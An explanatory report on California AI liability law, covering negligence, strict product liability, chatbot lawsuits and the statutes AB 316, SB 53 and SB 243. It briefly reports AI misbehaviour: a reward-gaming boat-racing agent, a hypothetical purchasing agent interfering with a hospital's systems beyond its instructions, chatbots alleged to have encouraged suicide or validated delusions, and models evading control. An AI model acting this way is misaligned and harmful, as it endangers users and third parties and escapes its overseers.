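# California's AI liability laws and the debate over strict liability for AI harms

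## What must an injured person prove under each kind of liability?

AI liability law determines who pays when an AI system harms someone and what the victim must prove to collect. In the United States, it is mostly state tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. Judges developed most tort rules case by case, long before neural networks existed. California's law matters more than most states' because many leading AI developers have their headquarters there and its legislature has passed statutes aimed at them.

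The main dispute is over whether an injured person should have to prove fault. Under negligence, the person must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the person must still prove that the company caused the harm, but not that it was careless. Some scholars and legislators want strict liability for the companies that train the most capable models, while industry groups want to keep the fault requirement. Existing law already mixes the two, despite their separate labels.

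### Negligence

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is rarely hard to establish when someone suffers a physical injury. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (Groban, 2026), the state Supreme Court's newest statement on the point, treats that section as a default rule to which judges may make exceptions. Judges decide whether to make one by weighing factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). Some factors concern foreseeability, namely how predictable the harm was, how certain it is that the claimant suffered it, and how closely it connects to the defendant's conduct. The rest concern policy, including moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on defendants and the availability of insurance. Judges apply the factors to whole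 categories of cases rather than to one defendant's particular circumstances.

*AB 316* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill on defences in AI cases, defines breach, the fault element of negligence, as conduct that creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm. For causation, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the pattern instruction that Californian judges read to juries, requires the claimant to prove that the defendant's negligence was "a substantial factor" in the harm. The negligence need not be the only factor. The claimant must also prove damage, meaning actual harm, so even reckless conduct does not support a negligence claim if it harms no one.

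### Strict liability and the defective product

Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove breach, but must still prove causation and damage. In product cases, they must also prove a defect. California courts apply strict liability to keepers of dangerous animals, certain products, and abnormally dangerous activities. An activity such as blasting is abnormally dangerous because it carries a high risk of serious harm even when people take reasonable care.

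The modern product rule comes from *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc*, in which Traynor (1963) held that a manufacturer is strictly liable when it puts an article on the market, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect in the article injures someone. William Greenman was using a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, when a piece of wood flew out of the machine and struck him on the forehead. His experts blamed inadequate set screws, which let ordinary vibration loosen the lathe's grip, and a jury awarded him $65,000. The manufacturer appealed, partly on the ground that he had waited too long (about ten and a half months) to give the notice that sales law required. Traynor held that the notice rule did not apply when an injured consumer sued a manufacturer with whom he had never dealt, and that Greenman did not need a warranty to hold the manufacturer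 liable. The purpose of strict liability, Traynor wrote, was to make manufacturers bear the cost of such injuries in place of victims "who are powerless to protect themselves".

Everything then depends on what counts as a defect. Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, gave examples of three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from what the maker intended, such as the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes.
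- A design defect is present in every unit, because the plan itself is unsafe. The example was an earthmoving machine built without rear-view mirrors.
- A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning or instruction, as with a telescope sold with poor directions for fitting its sun filter.

Every copy of an AI model is ordinarily the same as every other, so somebody suing over one will usually have to argue about design or warnings. (Whether a court will treat the model as a product in the first place is a separate fight.)

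*Barker* was about design. In 1970 Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a sloping building site. The load seemed to tip, his coworkers shouted at him to jump, and a falling piece of lumber hit him as he scrambled away. His experts said the loader should have had stabilizing arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The maker's experts said that he had used it on ground too steep for it, and that seat belts would have made a quick escape harder. The trial judge told the jury that a design defect meant a product was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and the jury found for the maker. The California Supreme Court reversed and set out two tests, either of which is enough to prove a design defect.

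Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product turns out to be less safe than ordinary consumers expect, provided that the injured person was using it as the maker intended or in another way that the maker could have foreseen. Under the risk-benefit test, the claimant must prove only that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Jurors may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been.

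Claimants would often prefer the consumer-expectation test, since it can spare them a dispute between expert engineers, but courts have narrowed its use for complicated products. In the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a two-year-old climbed into his mother's four-day-old Model X, where she had left the key fob, and drove it into her, fracturing her leg and pelvis. She relied on consumer expectations alone and lost before the jury could deliberate. The trial judge said she "may be right" that the car was defective, but the judges at both levels thought ordinary drivers had no settled minimum expectation of how its safety systems should behave in such a situation. By the same reasoning, the risk-benefit test would seem to apply to most claims about AI agents, software that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision.

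### How fault comes back in

A jury deciding whether an engineer was careless would consider the size of the danger, its likelihood, and the cost of avoiding it, which are roughly the same factors as in the risk-benefit test. The California Trial Lawyers Association objected to this similarity in *Barker*, arguing that any such weighing "rings of negligence".

Tobriner replied that juries have to weigh trade-offs because designers cannot avoid them. Moving a car's fuel tank might prevent an explosion in one kind of crash but cause more injuries in more common ones. He also pointed to two differences from negligence. The manufacturer, which has the technical evidence, bears the burden of proof. Jurors also judge the product in hindsight, so a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still lose.

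Later law has blurred the second difference. *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (Kruger, 2018) upheld a verdict for Toyota against a driver left quadriplegic when his 2005 pickup ran off a mountain road. His lawyers said electronic stability control, at an estimated $300 to $350 a truck, would have saved him. Toyota's witness told the jury that no manufacturer then fitted it to pickups as standard. The court ruled that a defendant may not use evidence of industry practice to show that it behaved reasonably, but may use it to show what trade-offs the design involved. The plaintiffs predicted that jurors would treat it as evidence of reasonable behavior anyway, which seems a fair worry.

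Failure-to-warn claims are even closer to fault-based liability. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) requires the claimant to prove that the risk was known, or knowable in light of generally accepted scientific knowledge, at the time of manufacture, distribution or sale. A defendant therefore has no duty, under strict liability or any other theory, to warn of a danger that no scientist could have identified at that time.

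The two doctrines also overlap because negligence, like strict liability, can require proof of a defect. In *Gilead*, patients who had taken an HIV drug conceded that it was not defective but sued because the company had been slow to develop a safer one. Groban rejected the claim, writing that negligence suits over products have long required a defect, though he left open whether they always must. Applied to AI, that reasoning would make it hard to sue a developer just for holding back a safer model while it sold an acceptable one.

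"Strict liability" can mean two different things. Strict liability for an activity makes a company pay for the harm the activity causes, while strict product liability makes it pay for harm from a defect. In a product case, much of the trial may then be about whether the product was safe enough.

### Who else can pay, and who else can sue

Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, liable for a wrong that another commits while acting on its behalf. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the employer was at fault, but must prove that the employee committed a wrong. The doctrine fits AI agents awkwardly because they are not legal persons and cannot commit torts. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, think it may still suit increasingly autonomous agents, whose work looks more like a service than a product.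 They also describe two claims against a business for its own carelessness: negligent selection, for choosing an agent without due diligence, and negligent supervision, for failing to monitor it.

Legislatures can create new claims by giving injured people a private right of action, which is a right to sue over a violation of a statute. A civil penalty is money the offender pays to the state for violating a statute, and it does not compensate victims. A law with heavy civil penalties but no private right of action may deter a company without giving the people it injures any new claim.

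AI statutes also differ in what they cover. Some cover frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models. Most of these statutes define frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. California's SB 53 of 2025 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Other statutes cover high-risk AI, which they define by its use in medicine, hiring, credit and other settings where errors can seriously affect safety or rights.

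The choice of definition tends to affect the choice of defendant. The developer of a frontier model cannot list everything its customers will do with it, but knows more than they do about its abilities and failures, and few companies train such models. That favours a rule aimed at developers, whatever the setting in which the harm occurs. With a tool for screening job applicants, the danger comes from the setting, where a small, cheap model can do as much damage as a large one. The deployer, the business that uses the system, chose that setting, so a duty on deployers to check and supervise the system makes more sense. Many systems will meet one definition but not the other.

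### Why AI strains proof of fault

Breach depends on whether the risk was foreseeable, and AI systems behave in ways their makers did not foresee. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection retold an early example from Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, who trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The system stopped racing and drove in circles around a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, because that scored more. A defendant can therefore admit that its system did something harmful but argue that no reasonable company would have expected it.

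The foreseeability requirement helps defendants less when a court describes the risk broadly. It is plainly foreseeable that AI agents will sometimes exceed their instructions, even though the exact sequence of events that injured one claimant almost never is. At least when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty, California courts use the broad description, asking whether the category of careless conduct is likely enough to lead to that kind of harm.

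The opacity of large models is a separate problem, because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and a claimant without access to the model or its records is even less able to. Without an explanation, it is hard to say which precaution was missing or whether it would have helped. The risk-benefit test eases this problem by shifting the burden of proof to the maker once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, whereas negligence law does not generally shift the burden.

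Proof can also be harder when several companies are involved, because each can blame the others. Gabison and Xian describe a market in which one firm supplies the model, a second builds an agent on it, and a third deploys the agent. Joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of several responsible parties, helps only after the victim has proved that at least one of them is liable.

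### The hospital example

A hypothetical incident helps compare the legal regimes. A wholesaler runs a purchasing agent built on a developer's frontier model. Nobody asks the agent to touch anyone else's systems, but it interferes with a hospital's ordering system. A patient goes without a drug and suffers $2 million of harm, and the hospital loses $5 million in revenue.

The patient has a physical injury, so a court would start by presuming a duty of care. Against the wholesaler, the patient must prove a careless act or omission, for example that it chose the agent without checking it, gave it more access than the job needed, or ignored signs that it was straying. Against the developer, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* would require proof that the company was negligent in designing or supplying the product, and after *Gilead* the patient would probably have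 to prove a defect as well. Poor testing would be an obvious allegation. The developer could answer that its tests matched the best available and did not reveal the problem, or that too many other parties stood between it and the harm for it to owe a duty.

To prove causation, the patient must show that the carelessness led to the interference, the interference to the missing drug, and the missing drug to the injury. If no reasonable safeguard would have stopped the agent, the failure to install one did not cause the injury. The companies would probably blame the hospital, for instance for keeping no reserve stock, but that would not clear them if their own negligence was still a substantial factor in the injury. The patient must then prove the $2 million in damages.

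The hospital must first establish that it was owed a duty of care, and it probably cannot. Its lost revenue looks like pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not arise from injury to a person or physical damage to property. *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (Cuéllar, 2019) concerned a four-month leak near Los Angeles that drove about 15,000 residents from their homes. Local businesses lost customers as a result and sued for lost income. The court rejected their claims because it saw no workable way to limit such claims once it allowed them. It did not decide whether the gas company had been careless.

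The main exception is a "special relationship", which exists when the defendant negligently carried out a transaction intended to benefit the claimant. For example, a restaurant could recover from a contractor that its landlord hired to renovate the premises if the contractor negligently finished late. The hospital would need a similar relationship, but the developer's deal with the wholesaler was not intended to benefit the hospital. The hospital could instead try to prove physical damage to its own property and trace the $5 million loss to that damage. A ruined server might qualify, but it would be much harder to argue that scrambled orders on a working machine do. If the hospital established a duty in either way, it would still have to prove breach and causation, as the patient must.

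## How are American courts applying existing law to AI harms?

American courts are applying ordinary negligence and product liability law to AI, mostly in suits over chatbots and mostly at an early stage. Many rulings so far decide motions to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the claimant would have no case even if every alleged fact were true. If the judge denies the motion, the claimant can demand documents and work towards a trial, but has not yet proved anything.

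### The leading cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. Her claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* included negligence, strict product liability, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. In May 2025, federal trial judge Anne Conway let several tort claims go ahead and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Google stayed in the case because Garcia had sufficiently alleged that it gave Character.AI significant assistance and knew of the harms, according to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that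 helped bring the suit.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence. The settlement was not yet final when *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* described it.

The leading California case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in them, and that OpenAI did nothing when its monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages. Their amended complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, pleads design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. If a judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product, they can still pursue the negligence claims.

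*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) recounts the Raines' argument that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. This argument is risky because the consumer-expectation test failed in *Harcourt*, the Tesla case. But ordinary people may well have firmer expectations about how a chatbot should talk to a suicidal teenager than about how a car's safety systems should respond to a toddler at the controls.

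In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve California suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, to be handled together and paused them until the courts assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The group was still open in October, when Tech Justice Law (2026) filed more suits that it expected to be added to the group. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and two concern adults who say the chatbot drove them into psychosis.

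Other suits concern violence against people who were not using the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Adams's estate sued in state court and Soelberg's estate in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal suit because it overlapped with the state one. He refused in April 2026 because the state proceedings would not resolve every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it caused the deaths.

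In a San Francisco case, an anonymous woman alleges that ChatGPT fueled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he used it to harass her. Her lawyers' complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), pleads negligence, product liability and negligent entrustment, the last of which is more often used against someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. In April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was a temporary emergency measure and did not find that OpenAI had done anything wrong. It does show that courts can sometimes use existing law to intervene before an injury, rather than only awarding damages afterward.

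### Product or service?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and courts have long hesitated to treat information as one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court, applying California law, rejected their product liability claim against the publisher. It reasoned that the ideas in a book are not a product, though its paper and print may be.

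Character Technologies made a similar argument, that its app was a service. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that this argument drew on the prevailing theory that software is not a product, which they see courts moving away from. Conway accepted the argument in part. She treated the app as a product only "so far as plaintiff’s claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", and not where they arise from the ideas or expressions within it (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). The app's failure to check users' ages, for instance, is a matter of design.

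The line will be hard to apply to a language model. A missing age check is clearly a feature of the app, but a dangerous sentence is both expression and the output of a system that the developer trained, and better training might have prevented it. An October 2026 suit in California state court raises this difficulty. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. A judge could compare the schedule to the mushroom encyclopedia, since the harm came from following written advice. But a malfunctioning device may be the better comparison, because no publisher sells a machine that writes new medical instructions for an individual reader.

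California judges can also postpone deciding whether an app is a product. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, McLaughlin (2023) held that at the pleading stage the claimants only had to allege that the Uber app was a product. Whether they could support that claim with evidence would be decided later.

### Is the output protected speech?

The First Amendment limits tort suits as well as statutes, because a court that awards damages for speech uses state power to punish it. If chatbot output counts as protected speech, a claimant who blames the words themselves may have to show that they fall within a narrow exception such as defamation or incitement. Incitement requires intent, which would be very difficult to prove for text that no human wrote.

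Conway accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words generated by a language model should qualify. She left the question open, so the headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) overstates her ruling. After the settlement, she will probably never decide the question.

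The same dispute has come up in a Florida federal case over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. In October 2026 she argued that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

A related social media case offers some encouragement to people suing over AI harms. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that in August 2026 a California federal judge again refused to block a state law on children's feeds, and told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech. The analogy is limited because a feed ranks other people's posts, while a chatbot produces its own sentences.

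### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

That difference should hurt AI companies under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 federal statute that protects online platforms from liability for content that others provide. The immunity does not cover content that the company helped create or develop. A chatbot's developer could argue that the user and the people who wrote the training data supplied the content, and that the model only rearranged it. This argument is weak when the model composes a new answer, but stronger when it copies a passage from someone else's web page. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and so falls outside the immunity, though his remark was not a ruling.

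Two California decisions from 2026 illustrate the limits of Section 230 for older technology. A federal judge ruled that it barred claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe while scammers filled it with their apps, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The judge dismissed the claims, but the claimants may amend their complaint. In the other case, a state judge tentatively refused to apply Section 230 to California's claims that TikTok's own features are addictive, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). A chatbot developer looks more like TikTok than Google in these cases, since claimants are attacking something the developer built.

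### Does the user's own act break the chain?

Causation may well be the companies' best defence. In *Raine*, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also pointed to his own account of having had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot.

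Causation is partly a factual dispute over whether the chatbot made a difference. California's substantial-factor test helps the Raines here, even if Adam's earlier troubles also contributed. OpenAI could also argue that, as a matter of law, a person's deliberate act ends everyone else's responsibility, and older cases often treated suicide that way. The usual modern answer is that a later act does not end a defendant's responsibility if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a psychiatric ward that leaves a suicidal patient unwatched cannot easily blame the patient. If the Raines can prove that OpenAI's systems flagged Adam's messages and nobody responded, they will have a good reply to the claim that his death was unforeseeable.

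Cases involving crimes against strangers are harder. In the Florida State case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California has required psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten, but a company that runs a chatbot does not automatically owe the same duty. Much will depend on what the company knew about the user.

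### Is the case law enough?

No reliable total of judgments and settlements exists, partly because companies often settle confidentially. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with families in Texas, Colorado and New York at the same time as with Garcia. At least one case has gone to judgment. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader who had seen the company's warnings about errors would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown negligence, and that he had suffered no harm for which he could recover damages.

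Those who think courts are coping can point out that judges have got this far without a new statute. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes judges rejecting blanket defences and asking whether a design behaves like something that product liability law already regulates. Lawsuits may also change conduct before anyone wins. OpenAI announced parental controls and better crisis referrals around the time the Raines sued, although bad publicity and pending legislation were also putting pressure on it to make such changes.

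The main objection to leaving AI harms to the courts is that litigation is slow. Almost two years passed between Setzer's death and the settlement, which left one trial judge's opinion that no other court has to follow. California trial court rulings have no precedential value either, as McLaughlin noted in the Uber case. Only an appeal can produce a binding rule, and a settlement usually prevents an appeal. The coordinated California cases still focus on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

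Case law is also developing unevenly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on one day in October, mainly over allegedly unfounded claims of safety. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel and may well disagree. Private lawyers favor claims that the law makes easy to bring. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) found that the fastest-growing type of suit against businesses that deploy AI accuses them of using chatbots to wiretap website visitors, with 30 new cases in 2025, up from 2 in 2021. California's wiretap statute allows $5,000 per violation, so claimants can largely avoid having to prove what an injury cost them.

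Autonomous systems could make the inconsistency worse. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) expect convoluted rulings because the law traces harm done by objects back to people, which works best when people can control and predict those objects. They concede that today's liability cases may be manageable, and California has already barred defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously. So far, courts have been willing to hear claims about chatbots but have settled few of the rules that define a developer's duties.

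Courts have settled even less about agents. In the hospital example, the patient could use Conway's reasoning to argue that the agent was a product with a defective design. The developer could hardly call the agent's interference with an ordering system speech, or content that somebody else provided, and the patient did nothing to break the chain of causation. But the leading cases all concern conversations, and none offers guidance on an agent that harms a stranger through two other businesses. Iowa's suit comes closer because it includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, but the claimant is a state.

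The hospital has less legal support for its claim. In November 2026, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts had brought against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Like the hospital, the districts were institutions seeking to recover for indirect harm.

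## What do California's AI statutes let victims and the state do?

Four recent California statutes most directly affect who pays when AI harms someone, and none imposes strict liability on developers. Two, both about companion chatbots, give injured people a new right to sue. AB 316 bars defendants from making one argument, and SB 53 lets the state collect civil penalties from the largest developers. People injured by other kinds of AI still rely mostly on the negligence and product liability claims that courts are now considering.

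| Statute | Who has duties or loses a defence | Who can sue | For how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (2025) | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Nobody new | No new sum |
| SB 53 (2025) | Developers of frontier models | The Attorney General; employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 243 (2025) | Operators of companion chatbot platforms | Anyone whom a violation injures | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
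| SB 1119 (2026) | Operators of companion chatbots, mainly those that admit children | Harmed children, or parents on their behalf; public prosecutors | The child's actual damages; penalties of up to $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child |

### AB 316 and the autonomy defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out that this rule covers the whole supply chain, from the company that trained the model to the business that deployed it, even if that business could see little of how the model worked.

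The barred argument is about causation. A developer might have argued that an autonomous agent's decision ended the developer's responsibility, just as a chatbot company might argue that a user's deliberate act ended its own. Since nobody can sue the agent, a victim who lost on that point could have had no one to collect from.

Defendants may still raise other defences and offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others (their share of the blame). The original bill did not state this explicitly. TechNet, which represents technology executives, and the California Chamber of Commerce warned that judges might exclude any evidence about an AI system's behaviour, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The Senate added the clarification in September 2025.

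The California Assembly's staff analysis *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes a hypothetical case. A company sells navigation software for self-driving cars but skips some recommended safety checks to save money, and never properly tests how the software handles construction zones. A car meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and severely injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian wins by proving that the design or testing was faulty, and the company cannot defend itself by saying that the AI "decided" to accelerate. It can still argue that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override.

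Under Proposition 51, which California voters passed in 1986, defendants in a negligence case divide only non-economic damages, such as those for pain and suffering, according to fault. A victim can collect all of the medical bills and lost wages from any one liable defendant. The analysis's claim that the carmaker's share of the fault would reduce what the pedestrian recovers is therefore too simple.

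Judges may find it hard to separate the argument AB 316 bars from those it permits. A developer that cannot argue that its agent acted on its own can still argue that no reasonable company would have predicted what the agent did, and it might use the same logs and expert witness to do so. The legislative record is unclear on this point. The California Assembly analysis describes the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably as "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose", but that sentence already appeared in a committee analysis from the spring, before the Senate added the wording that protects evidence of foreseeability. The enacted text should prevail, and if it does, AB 316 will do little for claimants who struggle to prove that a company should have foreseen the harm.

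TechNet also told legislators that the bill risked creating strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability. The bill's text supports this reading, since claimants must still prove every element of their case. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would not make any case easier to prove. The group wanted California to go further and create a liability regime for AI.

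### The Air Canada case

No California defendant appears to have tried the autonomy defence before the legislature abolished it. The example legislators cited was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims dispute decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow applications after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

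Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, rejected this argument, saying it in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those were Rivers's words, although a BBC article that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted attributed them to the airline. Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

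Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. *Moffatt* therefore illustrates AB 316 well, since the company could not blame its software but the customer still had to show that the company was careless. Rivers rejected the defence quickly, so the case is weak evidence that courts were about to accept it.

The predictions of a flood of lawsuits came mainly from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Abolishing a defence that nobody had used, and that would probably have failed, seems unlikely to cause one. Legislative staff accepted that removing the defence might encourage some people to sue, and estimated the staff cost of a day in court at about $10,500, but they could not estimate how many cases would follow. The better argument for the law is that it settles the question early. The Children's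 Advocacy Institute, a co-sponsor, noted that courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability rules as a corner store.

### SB 53 and the Attorney General

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers duties to the state and the public at large. It covers every developer of a frontier model and places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

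A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The statute does not prescribe how safe a model has to be, so a company that publishes a modest framework and follows it has complied with that part of the law.

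"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
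- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The duty to report incidents also covers smaller harms. A "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. The developer must report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

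Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no civil penalty under the statute if they don't. Employees who assess or manage these risks can sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger, but victims have no private right of action.

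SB 53 might still help a victim indirectly, because it preserves every existing remedy. A claimant in a negligence case could show the jury that a developer had broken its own published framework. California's Evidence Code also creates a rebuttable presumption of negligence if the defendant violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute aimed to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. Skipping a safety test that the framework promised might meet these conditions, but a late incident report rarely would, since the injury has already happened by the time the report is due.

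Legislators had considered a stronger bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to update which developers the law covers, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and excused misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

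Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee gives a similar explanation, that the amendments addressed opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the bill, while Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it even after the cuts. The amendments changed less for people seeking compensation than the list of cuts suggests, since neither the audits nor the $10 million penalty would have paid victims anything. The bill's much broader predecessor, SB 1047, was vetoed in 2024.

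### The right to sue over companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that businesses use only for customer service or their own operations, most video game characters, and simple voice assistants. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT could well fit the definition, though its operator would probably dispute that.

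SB 243 requires the operator to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it is human. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users in crisis to a hotline or similar service. The law also adds rules for users the operator knows are minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break.

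Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees and a court order to stop the conduct. The fixed minimum matters when the harm is modest, because few lawyers would take such a case for the actual damages alone.

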